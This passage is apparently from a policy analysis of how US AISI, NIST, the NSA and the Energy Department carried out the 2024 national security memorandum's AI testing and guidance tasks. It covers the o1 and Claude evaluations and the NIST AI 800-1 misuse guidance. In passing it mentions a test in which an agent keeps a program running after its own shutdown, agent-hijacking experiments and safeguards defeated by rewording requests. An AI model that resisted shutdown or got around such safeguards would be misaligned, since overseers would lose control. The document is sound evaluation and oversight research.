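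Strict marking caused some of the fall. In one case o1 answered 380 for the length of a DNA segment when the correct answer was 379, and received no credit. An error that small could matter a little or a lot, depending on the laboratory work. US AISI said it was still uncertain how o1's scores translated into real-world risk. UK AISI again withheld its biology findings.

### Software and AI development

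On the US challenges in improving other AI models, o1 averaged about one percentage point less than the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview, well within the margin of error. It scored 41% on speeding up a language model, compared with 14% for the next-best model. If only the best of ten attempts counts, o1 comes first overall with 81%, followed by o1-preview with 78% and the upgraded Sonnet with 73%.

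The largest gap in the exercise was in UK AISI's software engineering tests, where o1 scored 50% and the upgraded Sonnet 67%. About 40% of that gap came from one family of challenges, Bugged Tools, in which the agent has to use external tools and notice when they are faulty. On these challenges, o1 succeeded in 24% of single attempts, compared with 72% for the upgraded Sonnet and 73% for o1-preview. Bugged Tools also accounts for most of o1's shortfall against o1-preview in software engineering.

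A model that has trouble calling tools would be expected to collapse on this family. The collapse could also reflect a real weakness at spotting faulty tools, and the scores cannot separate the two explanations. Across all UK AISI's shorter challenges, o1's average success rate was lower than the upgraded Sonnet's in single attempts (55% against 58%) but higher when ten attempts were allowed (84% against 81%). These gaps are small, but they fit the view that o1 often had the ability and failed to use it consistently.

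In general reasoning, o1 nearly tied with o1-preview. In machine learning, o1 and the upgraded Sonnet each succeeded in 2% of attempts.

### Why the November and December scores do not match

The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on AI development in the November report but 49% in December, although the institutes described the same product and benchmark both times. The December results lack one of the nine original challenges, on predicting house prices, but that does not explain the fall, because scores also fell on the eight challenges with results in both rounds. On those eight, the upgraded Sonnet dropped from 58% to 49% and the older Sonnet from 44% to 30%.

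US AISI had changed the test conditions since November. Each attempt could then run to 60 messages, with a ten-minute limit on each use of a tool, so an attempt could in principle last ten hours. In December, US AISI allowed 100 messages but capped total tool-running time at two hours. The extra messages should have helped the models, but the cap may have hurt them on challenges that require long training runs. For example, the upgraded Sonnet's score on one image-recognition challenge fell from 79% to 53%. US AISI also doubled the number of attempts from five to ten, which makes an average less variable but does not raise it.

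The upgraded Sonnet may have differed slightly between rounds, because the institutes tested a pre-release version in the first and the released version in the second. This cannot fully explain the lower scores, since the older Sonnet had been on sale since June and its score fell more than the upgraded model's. Chance also played a part, as the older Sonnet's score for speeding up a language model fell from 47% to 3%, and its individual attempts in November had varied widely.

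Where the limits stayed the same, as in the US cyber test, the two Sonnets' scores moved by only one challenge each.

Similar scores can also be misleading. The upgraded Sonnet's result in UK software engineering went from 66% to 67%, but its average on the six families of challenges used in both rounds rose to 75%. UK AISI had added a seventh family, in which the agent had to keep a program working after its own shutdown while an adversary tried to stop it. The upgraded Sonnet succeeded in only 21% of those attempts, which lowered its overall average.

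Under the same conditions, o1 and the upgraded Sonnet scored one point apart on AI development. Comparing Sonnet's 57% from November with o1's 48% from December would wrongly suggest that o1 was much worse. The scores are useful for comparing models within one round, with allowance for o1's faults, but not for measuring progress between rounds. To measure progress, the institutes would have to run the old and new models again on the same challenges with the same limits, as they did for the reference models in December.

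## Whether the two-model goal was met

US AISI tested two models before the deadline of 22 April 2025. It reached that number by December 2024 if its test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished before the memorandum, is counted along with its test of o1. Otherwise, it had tested only o1 by the time Biden left office and reached two in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There is less evidence that US AISI met the task's other requirements, which specified the risks the tests had to cover and who had to receive the results.

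The required number of models was easy to reach. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* noted when the memorandum came out that US AISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. To test two models, US AISI needed two suitable releases in six months and continued cooperation from the companies.

### The count on 20 January 2025

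In section 3.3(e)(i), the White House gave US AISI 180 days from 24 October 2024 to pursue tests of at least two frontier models "prior to their public deployment or release".

The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet before its release on 22 October, two days before the memorandum was signed and the 180 days began. The technical report from US AISI and UK AISI also gives 10 October as the release date in one place, probably by mistake, since Anthropic's identifier for the model ends in 20241022. Either date falls before the signing. Only the public report came after it, on 19 November, and the task was to test models rather than publish reports.

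The strict reading, which leaves out the upgraded Sonnet, is more natural because "shall pursue" is an instruction about future conduct, and a President has little reason to order an agency to do what it has just done. There is still a case for counting the Sonnet test, since the memorandum set a latest date and did not expressly exclude earlier work. If the aim was to give the government some experience of testing frontier models by the spring of 2025, a test from October served that aim as well as one from November.

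OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, six weeks after the signing. Neither the institutes nor OpenAI published the dates of the tests. US AISI and UK AISI described only "a limited period of pre-deployment access", and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions their tests of "a version of the o1 model" without giving results. The institutes gave OpenAI their findings before 5 December. They compared o1 with the released version of the upgraded Sonnet, so they must have run at least those comparisons after 22 October. Most of the work probably took place between late October and early December, although some could have begun before the signing.

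By inauguration day, US AISI had tested two models by the lenient count and one by the strict count. It had three months left to test another.

### Models released before the April deadline

The main evidence for later models comes from system cards, which developers publish with a new model to describe its testing. The table adds these models to the two from 2024.

| Model | Release | Evidence of a US AISI test before release | US results published | Strict count |
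|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | Joint report | Yes | No, tested too early |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Joint report | Yes | Yes |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | None in OpenAI's card | – | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Anthropic's statement | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | None in OpenAI's card | – | No |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | OpenAI's statement that it gave access | No | Probably |

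The testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought the number of models tested to at least two. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the US and UK institutes "conducted pre-deployment testing" of the model under their voluntary agreements with the company. Anthropic used their analysis when it decided which of its AI Safety Levels applied, and gave both institutes its own report on the model's capabilities. The card is undated, but a timeline in *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a commentary on the models, places it in February 2025.

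This account comes from the developer, not the government. Still, Anthropic would have gained little by inventing a test that US AISI could deny, and the statement is specific about how the company used the results. Anthropic tested six versions of the model during development and did not specify which of them US AISI received. It also gave no dates, so US AISI may have started the work under Biden and finished it under Trump. Neither omission affects the count, because the model was released about two months before the deadline.

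OpenAI mentioned no government test in its cards for o3-mini and GPT-4.5, both released in the same period. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI (2025) listed one outside red-teaming organization, the security company Gray Swan. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI (2025) named two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. Because OpenAI acknowledged US AISI in its cards for o1 and o3, the omission is some evidence that no government test of these two models took place, but it is not proof, since nothing obliged the company to list every evaluator.

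The task did not require US AISI to test every release, so the institute could skip both models and still comply. GPT-4.5 may not have qualified as a frontier model. The original card included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* noted was missing from an updated card. OpenAI also reported that the model did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of its tests for dangerous capabilities. The company's label does not decide whether the model qualified, because the memorandum's definition depends on performance.

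The apparent gap for o3-mini is more interesting because it was the first model that OpenAI rated "medium" for autonomy risk, mainly for its coding ability. Autonomous behavior is one of the risks named in the task. OpenAI judged that the model still did poorly at realistic AI research, so the rating did not signal an emergency. But anyone choosing models to test by those risks would have had good reason to include it.

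OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini six days before the deadline. In the models' joint card, OpenAI (2025) reported giving US AISI early access to both to evaluate their cyber and biological capabilities. It repeated this about o3 in its answers to a July 2025 questionnaire, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Both times OpenAI described access "to conduct evaluations", which is a weaker claim than Anthropic's statement that testing happened. The card includes findings from METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs, but none from US AISI. The institute is unlikely to have accepted access and not used it, so both models probably belong in the count.

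Customers could not yet use o3 as a general-purpose model, although OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, says that the company's "deep research" product ran on an early version of o3 adapted for web browsing. If that partial availability ruled out o3, it would also rule out o1, since OpenAI had offered o1-preview from September 2024. Excluding both would still leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, if US AISI used its access, o4-mini.

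The strict count therefore reached two in February 2025 and probably four by the deadline. The lenient count is one higher throughout. The total would fall below two only if a reader rejected Anthropic's statement or excluded o1, and also gave no weight to OpenAI's account of access in April.

### Why the Llama exercise does not count

US AISI also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B during the 180 days, working with UK AISI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute in October and November 2024. The three institutes ran the exercise before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held in San Francisco on 20 November. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise.

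Meta had already released Llama 3.1 405B as an open model, so the exercise was not a pre-release test. It does fit the role that Section 3.3(c) gave US AISI in testing models after release. The exercise would also not have counted toward the goal because none of its three public benchmarks measures a risk named in the task. The benchmarks covered grade-school mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages, and the institutes acknowledged that models had probably already reached the ceiling on at least two of the three. The institutes chose them to learn how to test a model together, not to produce safety findings.

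The institutes' results do help in interpreting the other tests. On the mathematics questions, their scores at first differed by more than five percentage points. They compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how long it let the model write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%. On reading comprehension, US AISI scored the model at 82.7% and UK AISI at 73.3%. US AISI had told the model to reason step by step and had spent more time refining the instructions. If the set-up can shift a score by nine points on a simple benchmark, a single government score for a harder skill such as hacking should be read cautiously.

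### Which of the named risks the tests covered

The task listed four kinds of capability, plus any other risks US AISI identified. The table compares this list with the published reports on the upgraded Sonnet and o1 and with what the developers disclosed about the 2025 tests.

| Capability named in the task | Published reports on the upgraded Sonnet and o1 | Developers' statements about the 2025 tests |
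|---|---|---|
| Aiding offensive cyber operations | Measured by both institutes | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; US and UK access to o3 and o4-mini |
| Speeding up biological weapons development | US AISI measured general laboratory skills; UK AISI withheld its findings | Claude 3.7 Sonnet; US and UK access to o3 and o4-mini |
| Speeding up chemical weapons development | No published result | US and UK analysis for Anthropic; UK access to o3 and o4-mini |
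| Carrying out malicious behavior autonomously | Indirect evidence only | Autonomy tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet; UK access to o3 and o4-mini |
| Automating the development and deployment of such models | Tests of improving ordinary models | Not specified |

Cyber is the clearest match. Both institutes had the models attack practice systems, which is close to the capability in question. UK AISI's tests also partly covered the planning and execution of attacks.

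The published evidence on biology measures weapons risk only indirectly, because US AISI's questions were about ordinary laboratory research. A model that failed them would be unlikely to help much with a weapon, but passing them doesn't show whether a model could help. Outsiders cannot tell whether UK AISI's unpublished work tested weapons risk more directly.

Neither report includes a chemical-weapons result. The task referred to "biological and/or chemical weapons", so read literally, a biology test alone would satisfy it. But chemical weapons were part of US AISI's general remit under section 3.3(c), and there is some evidence that it worked on them. Anthropic wrote in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that it ran no chemical tests itself and relied partly on "chemical risk analysis performed by the UK and US AISIs". It did not name the models that the analysis covered or give any findings,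 and the public cannot read the analysis.

For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI assigned chemical and autonomy evaluations only to UK AISI. US AISI's access was for cyber and biology. The memorandum gave the testing task to US AISI, so UK AISI's tests count towards it only if the two institutes were working together, as they had been in 2024. A joint program could reasonably divide the work this way, but OpenAI did not describe the 2025 tests as joint.

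Autonomous malicious behavior is harder to match to a test. The task concerned what a model could do without human direction. An agent shows some of that ability when it breaks into a practice system by itself or, as in one family of UK AISI's o1 challenges, keeps a program running after the agent's own shutdown. Neither report treats the risk separately or draws a conclusion about it.

The last named risk was that a model might automate the building and deployment of other dangerous models. US AISI tested models on improving ordinary AI models, which is relevant because building a harmful model would take much of the same engineering skill. But an agent that can tune an image classifier may be far from able to build a model that can run cyberattacks, and US AISI did not test deployment.

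The test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have filled several of these gaps. Anthropic said it covered the domains in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cybersecurity, and autonomous capabilities. That is the closest match to the memorandum's list of any test in the period, but no government results from it are public. Outsiders can examine the tests of the upgraded Sonnet and o1 in detail, but those tests covered fewer of the named risks.

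The missing results matter more because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearer to a dangerous threshold. In Anthropic's own trials, the model gave novices some help in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, although every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would need the stricter safeguards of its ASL-3 level, so an independent government assessment would have been especially useful. The lack of a published assessment is a loss to the public, but it did not breach the task because the memorandum did not require US AISI to publish one.

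### Who received the findings

US AISI had to send feedback on risks and "any appropriate mitigations prior to deployment" to the developers, the National Security Advisor and, "as appropriate", other agencies. It is unclear whether "prior to deployment" applies to the feedback or only to the mitigations, but developers can't fix a problem before release unless they hear about it by then.

There is good evidence that developers received the test findings. OpenAI had the findings on o1 before release, and Anthropic had those on the upgraded Sonnet before release. Anthropic used the institutes' analysis in its safety decision on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it must have received the analysis before deciding. OpenAI did not mention any feedback from US AISI on o3 or o4-mini. There is also no public record of US AISI recommending a specific mitigation for any of these models.

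Other agencies saw at least part of the o1 results, because their specialists helped with the tests. Helping with a test is different from receiving its findings, but the NSA and CISA specialists read transcripts that reveal more than a summary would.

No public document shows that findings reached the National Security Advisor. Jake Sullivan, who held the post until 20 January 2025, had presented the memorandum in a speech at the National Defense University, according to FedScoop, so his office had an obvious interest in the first test to follow it. His staff could read the public report on o1 from 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. US AISI could easily have briefed them privately before then, and such a briefing would normally leave no public trace. It could just as easily have briefed Sullivan's successor privately on the 2025 tests.

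### A duty of effort or a duty to cover the list

On one view, US AISI did what the memorandum required, which was only to "pursue" the tests. It went well beyond asking companies for access, completing the o1 test within six weeks of the signing and at least one more test by the end of February, with a change of administration in between.

The opposing view rests on the next sentence of the White House text, which says the testing "shall assess" the named capabilities. That sentence does not mention effort or cooperation. The o1 test, the only one in the strict count with a published report, has no chemical result, no direct measure of autonomous malicious behavior and only a rough proxy for the automated development of dangerous models. The o1 test therefore fell short if every test had to cover the whole list.

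However, the sentence does not clearly require that. "This testing" can also refer to the program as a whole, so the Claude 3.7 Sonnet test could supply what the o1 test lacked. The memorandum also set no minimum depth, so a short unpublished assessment of chemical risk might have been enough. Even on these readings, nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether the 2025 tests completed the list.

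Each view is largely right about a different sentence of the memorandum. The government has met the duty to pursue tests of two models, even on the strict count. On the public evidence, it has partly met the duty to assess the named risks. Cyber risks are well covered, and chemical weapons are the clearest gap.

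## Guidance and benchmarks for AI developers

US AISI also had until 22 April 2025 to produce guidance for developers on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models, and benchmarks or other methods for assessing the models' general capabilities. It published a detailed draft of the guidance, NIST AI 800-1, on 15 January 2025, but no final version appears to have followed. It published no recommended benchmarks by the deadline. A related draft, NIST AI 800-2, came out in January 2026 and explains how to run benchmarks but does not say which ones to use.

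US AISI released a first draft of the guidance in July 2024, before the memorandum. Its second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), cites section 3.3(e)(ii) of the memorandum in a note, so the institute evidently meant it to respond to the memorandum as well as the earlier executive order.

### What NIST AI 800-1 advises

The guidelines are voluntary and mainly for companies that train foundation models. They deal only with deliberate misuse. US AISI set seven objectives, suggested practices for each, and listed records that a developer could keep to show what it had done. In order, a developer should:

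1. Identify the risks before training. The developer predicts what the planned model will be able to do from "proxy models", which are similar models already in use. It then writes threat profiles, each setting out who might misuse the model, the steps they would have to take, where the model could help and what harm would result. It estimates the likelihood and severity of each.
2. Plan how to manage them. The developer decides which safeguards each dangerous capability would require, and what it will do if tests show that they are inadequate.
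3. Protect the model from theft, if necessary. If safety depends on keeping a model confidential, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.
4. Measure the risk. Cheap automated tests come first. If they are inconclusive or suggest danger, the developer moves on to more precise and expensive ones. A red team with resources close to a real attacker's also tries to get around the safeguards.
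5. Reduce the risk before release. The developer needs evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. If the remaining risk is too high, it considers changing or delaying the release. US AISI suggested leaving a "margin of safety", since attackers keep learning after a model is out.
6. Monitor for misuse and respond. This includes plans for handling incidents, legal protection for outside safety researchers and rewards for people who report flaws.
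7. Disclose what it has done, through regular public reports and by sharing verified cases of misuse with other developers and incident databases.

US AISI left each organization to decide how much risk is too much, based on its own "risk tolerances", so two companies could follow all seven steps with similar models and make opposite decisions about release. The guidelines therefore do not provide a common safety standard, though they can make those decisions more careful and easier to examine.

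### Marginal risk

According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, one aim of the second draft was to clarify the importance of "marginal risk". This is the extra risk that a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including other AI models. Since US AISI defined risk as a combination of the probability and size of a harm, the simplest case is:

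marginal risk = (probability of harm with the model − probability without it) × size of the harm

Suppose a new model raises an amateur's chance of carrying out some attack from 1% with existing tools to 3%, and a well-equipped state laboratory's chance from 90% to 91% (these numbers are invented). The model triples the amateur's chance but hardly matters to the laboratory. US AISI made the same point about professional laboratories, which may already be able to make known pathogens without a model's help. A model can also add risk by making attacks that are already possible cheaper or more frequent.

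The joint tests of the upgraded Sonnet and o1 similarly compared each model with others already on the market. This approach is weak because the baseline rises with every release. If five successive models each add two percentage points to an amateur's chance of success, no single release looks alarming, but together they add ten points. Updating the baseline, as US AISI advised, does not solve this problem, because the new baseline includes the earlier models. Comparing people who have the model with people who have no AI help would show the full increase.

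Marginal risk matters especially for open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can reasonably argue that releasing a model weaker than those already available adds little risk. But if that argument is wrong, the developer has few ways to undo the release, as US AISI noted.

### The new appendices on testing

The second draft added an appendix on evaluation methods and two more on particular threats, one for chemical and biological misuse and one for cyber misuse. The first sorts tests partly by how closely they resemble real misuse. From closest to most distant, the types and some of US AISI's examples are:

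- a close match, such as an authorized attempt to break into a real computer system
- a safe substitute, such as helping someone make a harmless biological agent with properties similar to a dangerous one
- one step of the misuse, such as helping novices with a difficult part of a laboratory procedure
- a task that needs similar skills, such as ordinary biology research
- a simpler task, such as finding security flaws in short pieces of code

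The more distant tests are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. A model that fails an easy task will probably fail a much harder one, but passing the easy task shows little about whether it can do the harder one. This is why US AISI recommended starting with cheap tests. However, it warned in the chemical and biological appendix that the best models often match human experts on the simpler tasks, which makes those tasks less useful for ruling out danger. US AISI's biology questions in the joint tests are among the more distant tests. Its capture-the-flag tests were closer to real hacking, but US AISI recommended such contests mainly for comparing models with one another.

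The chemical and biological appendix distinguishes states from three kinds of non-state actor: an organized violent group, a trained scientist working alone, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It discusses which barriers a model might lower for each. For example, a model cannot provide a laboratory, but it might help with troubleshooting or make a daunting project seem manageable.

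US AISI described four ways to test for this. The quickest is a benchmark of hundreds or thousands of questions. Developers can also have experts grade a model's instructions for a specific task, or let experts question the model freely. The fourth method is an uplift study, which compares people who use a model with people who do not. US AISI considered these studies generally more reliable than expert assessment, because they measure what people can accomplish.

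It advised researchers running uplift studies to recruit enough participants to rule out a worrying effect, test skills directly instead of relying on self-reports, and keep the groups from sharing information. It also advised them to look closely at the best performers, since a small average improvement can hide a large one for a few people. Some uplift studies use only computer tasks, and others cover planning from the first idea to release of the agent. The most thorough involve real laboratory work, which is expensive and needs specialized facilities.

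For developers with fewer resources, US AISI suggested comparing a new model with one whose risks are better understood. Its example appears to contain an error. As printed, laboratory studies find that model A gives "sufficient uplift" for making a virus, and a developer concludes that model B's risk is manageable because B scores much lower than A. But B could be weaker than A and still be dangerous. The conclusion would follow if the studies had found that A gave too little help, which is probably what US AISI meant.

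Developers following the appendix would also depend on the government, because companies understand their models but agencies hold much of the information about who might attempt an attack and how. US AISI suggested that agencies provide suitable threat profiles, so even if the guideline had been finished, developers would have needed information that was not in it.

Cyber misuse has its own appendix, and the main text shows how the threat profiles apply to it. A criminal gang and a foreign state might both use a model to find software vulnerabilities, but with different aims and resources, so a developer should assess them separately.

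### How the draft compares with the memorandum's five topics

The White House required the guidance to cover five topics, (A) to (E). The second draft covers four fully and one partly.

| Topic in the memorandum | Coverage | Relevant parts of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Measuring capabilities relevant to biological, chemical and cyber threats | Full | Fourth objective and the three new appendices |
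| (B) Addressing societal risks, such as harassment and impersonation | Partial | Advice on sexual images of children and real people, and a brief mention of fraud |
| (C) Developing measures to prevent malicious or improper use | Full | Fifth objective and an appendix with six groups of safeguards |
| (D) Testing whether safeguards work | Full | Red-teaming and security tests |
| (E) Managing risk from before development through to release | Full | All seven objectives |

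"Full" means that the draft gives usable advice on the topic, even if the problem remains unsolved. On topic (D), for example, US AISI admitted that few techniques exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions. It described existing safeguards as often "brittle", because a user can sometimes defeat them by rewording a request.

The guidance clearly falls short on topic (B), harassment and impersonation. US AISI treated sexual images of real people, which can be both, as a current harm and suggested removing known examples from training data. But the guidance has no appendix on either subject, and its advice is thin compared with the 16 pages on chemical and biological misuse. For risks outside the guidance's scope, US AISI referred readers to other guidance, including NIST's profile for generative AI.

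The memorandum's opening instruction was also broader than the five topics. It called for guidance on risks to "safety, security, and trustworthiness", but US AISI expressly left out accidental harms to public safety. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, pointed out that the draft also would not help developers prevent improper bias or unlawful discrimination. The group still welcomed US AISI's decision to state the document's limits more clearly.

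### What outside groups wanted changed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST. Several asked for substantive changes. The SIIA, a software industry association, wanted US AISI to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance did not yet exist, and to allow for differences between models. The second draft partly addresses this by noting that some objectives may be hard to achieve given the current state of the science.

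In its response to the first draft, the think tank IAPS proposed reorganizing the objectives to follow a model's life from before training to the analysis of incidents. The second draft still has seven objectives and includes a diagram matching them to stages of development. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for a way to report misuse after release and for attention to systems in which several AI models interact. The second draft covers incident reporting under its seventh objective. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

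The second round of comments closed on 15 March 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology responded, as did the Institute for Security and Technology (2025), which offered material from four of its reports on malicious use, cybersecurity and compliance. US AISI then had 38 days to finalize the draft before the deadline.

### Whether US AISI issued a final version

It almost certainly did not. The evidence comes from three NIST sources of unequal value:

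- A web page, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), lists only the second draft and still invites comments by March 2025. Its last update was on 17 January 2025, so it cannot show what happened afterwards.
- Slides by NIST (2026), dated 27 March 2026, are more informative. They list CAISI's guidelines for AI evaluations and related publications, including NIST AI 800-2 as a draft, NIST AI 800-3 and NIST AI 800-4. They also list two sets of guidelines still to come, on the security of AI agents and on preventing others from copying a model's abilities. NIST AI 800-1 is in neither group, although the same slide gives "guidelines for frontier developers" as a goal.
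- The center's list of updates, as NIST showed it in early December 2026, includes the second draft but no final version. The list is incomplete, since it also lacks the announcement of the 800-2 draft.

None of this is an official statement that NIST abandoned the guidance. But the slides were a natural place to mention a finished or nearly finished document, and NIST would have had no reason to keep guidance for developers private.

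The task is therefore partly done, because publishing a draft for comment falls short of "shall issue". US AISI was still asking for corrections. It called its chemical and biological advice "initial considerations" and warned that some cross-references between that appendix and the main text might not match. There is a case for calling the task done, because the draft was public three months before the deadline and developers could follow it straight away. The difference between a draft and a final version also matters less in practice for voluntary advice than for a regulation.

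On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a new draft, SP 2400-801, for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that NIST (2026) also used in a November draft on attacks against AI systems. SP 2400-801 overlaps with the uplift studies in NIST AI 800-1, but NIST has not presented it as a replacement. It came more than five months after the memorandum ceased to apply.

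### The missing benchmarks

For the second product, the White House told US AISI to "develop or recommend" benchmarks or other methods for assessing models in science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning. US AISI could add other general capabilities relevant to national security and public safety. General skills matter because they can make a model useful for many harmful purposes, including some that no specialized test covers.

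Three things that US AISI published before the deadline come close to meeting this requirement, but none does. Its appendix on evaluation methods named MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as examples of public benchmarks. It did not recommend them for measuring general capabilities, and the two would not properly cover mathematics and coding. The joint reports on the upgraded Sonnet and o1 show which benchmarks the institutes chose for their own tests, but not which ones they thought others should use. In January 2025, US AISI published experiments on hijacking AI agents, in which an attacker tricks an agent into following harmful instructions, but these measure security rather than general ability.

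The benchmark task therefore had no public result by 22 April 2025. The lack of a publication is weaker evidence of inaction here than it is for the guidance, because US AISI could "develop" a method without publishing it. According to the slides from NIST, CAISI was running automated tests of software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics by March 2026. It clearly had methods for most of the areas in the memorandum by then, but the slides do not show when it adopted them or whether it built them itself.

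### Whether NIST AI 800-2 fills the gap

CAISI released the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, more than nine months after the deadline. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary advice for technical staff who test language models and agents. Its three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results.

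In the joint test of Llama 3.1, differences in set-up moved one score by nine percentage points. Common practices like those in the draft would make such scores easier to compare. But the memorandum called for tests, or at least a list of good ones. The draft instead explains how to run them, so an evaluator who wants to know how good a model is at mathematics still has to find a suitable test.

The phrase "or other methods" arguably covers a procedure for running benchmarks, since that is a way to assess capabilities. On that more generous reading, the draft is a late and partial answer. It is partial because the White House tied the methods to particular subjects, and general benchmarking instructions do not measure ability in any of them. NIST's announcement did not present the draft as a response to the memorandum.

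A companion publication, NIST AI 800-3, uses three named benchmarks to illustrate a statistical technique, the generalized linear mixed model, but does not recommend them as the best tests of science or reasoning. NIST applied the technique to the results of 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. In many cases, the technique measured the uncertainty in a model's score more precisely than current methods did.

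Comments on NIST AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights and civil society groups supported the effort and hoped it would be strengthened and expanded. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments it received, so there is no complete public record of them.

No final version of NIST AI 800-2 had appeared on the center's incomplete list of updates by early December 2026, and the draft is the latest version with a public record. In July 2026, an international network of AI institutes that includes the United States completed its first guidance on evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance from the network, now called NAAIMES, already referred readers to NIST AI 800-2 for more detail on testing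 agents (NAAIMES, 2026).

In July 2026, when the memorandum was no longer in force, NIST also started a program that is closer to a benchmark. It tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

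## Government testing of cyber and nuclear risks

US AISI wrote its guidance for the public, but two other agencies could carry out their tasks almost entirely in secret. By 21 February 2025, the NSA had to develop the ability to run classified tests of whether AI models could aid cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy had to seek to develop the same ability for nuclear and radiological risks. The department also had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model by 22 April.

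There is good evidence that NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, tested Anthropic's Claude models in a top-secret environment, starting before the memorandum. It is unclear whether NNSA met the memorandum's 30-day limit for an evaluation. Official statements show that the NSA joined a testing taskforce and lent US AISI some specialists, but they contain nothing about the NSA's deadline.

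### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024, 27 days after Biden signed the memorandum, US AISI announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with itself as chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office
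- the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories
- DHS, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

The ten laboratories included Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three that work on nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024).

The members planned to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks, assess national security risks jointly and hold red-teaming exercises. They would cover nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, along with critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

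NIST said the taskforce "operationalizes the whole-of-government approach to AI safety" that the memorandum had directed. None of the testing tasks required a taskforce, but Section 3.3(f) told the NSA and the Department of Energy to coordinate with US AISI, and the taskforce gave them a place to do so. Creating it may have helped the agencies with their tasks, but it did not complete any of them.

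There is little public evidence that the taskforce tested anything. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the ten, announced its membership on 27 December 2024. PNNL (2024) quoted Jessica Baweja, one of the laboratory's two representatives, who was describing future work when she called the taskforce "an opportunity" for experts to evaluate models before deployment. Specialists from several member agencies, including the NSA, had already helped US AISI test o1, but it is unclear whether the taskforce arranged this.

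NIST updated its announcement in May 2026 to report that TRAINS had kept growing under CAISI and had participants from more than 10 agencies. The growth shows that agencies still considered the group worth joining 18 months later, after a change of administration, but the update does not name any model the taskforce had tested or any method it had produced.

### The NSA's capability for cyber testing

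The White House wanted the NSA to be capable of "rapid systematic classified testing". The NSA therefore needed a procedure that it could repeat quickly on new models, and a study of one model would not have been enough. A classified test can draw on attack methods and intelligence that the government cannot put in a public benchmark, so it could reveal dangers that US AISI's capture-the-flag challenges would miss.

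The memorandum set no date by which the NSA had to use this capability, whereas the Department of Energy had to evaluate a frontier model within 60 days of its own capability deadline. The NSA could therefore have complied without testing any company's model, leaving developers with nothing to disclose.

The taskforce announcements name the NSA as a member but do not mention its deadline. The NSA's help in testing o1 shows it had staff who could judge a model's hacking attempts, but US AISI ran that test. Government Executive (2026) reported that the June 2026 memorandum gives the NSA's director a role in protecting American models from theft, which is a different job from testing them.

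None of this shows whether the NSA had a working system by 21 February 2025 or built one later. Because the capability is classified, the lack of a public result is only weak evidence that the NSA failed.

### NNSA's tests of Claude

The Department of Energy started from a stronger position because NNSA and the national laboratories had been working with Anthropic since April 2024, six months before the memorandum. Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to work with them on evaluating a model in a top-secret environment.

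Nuclear risk is hard for a company to assess alone because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Staff without access to it may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about weapons is accurate or reveals something sensitive, but NNSA has experts who can judge both.

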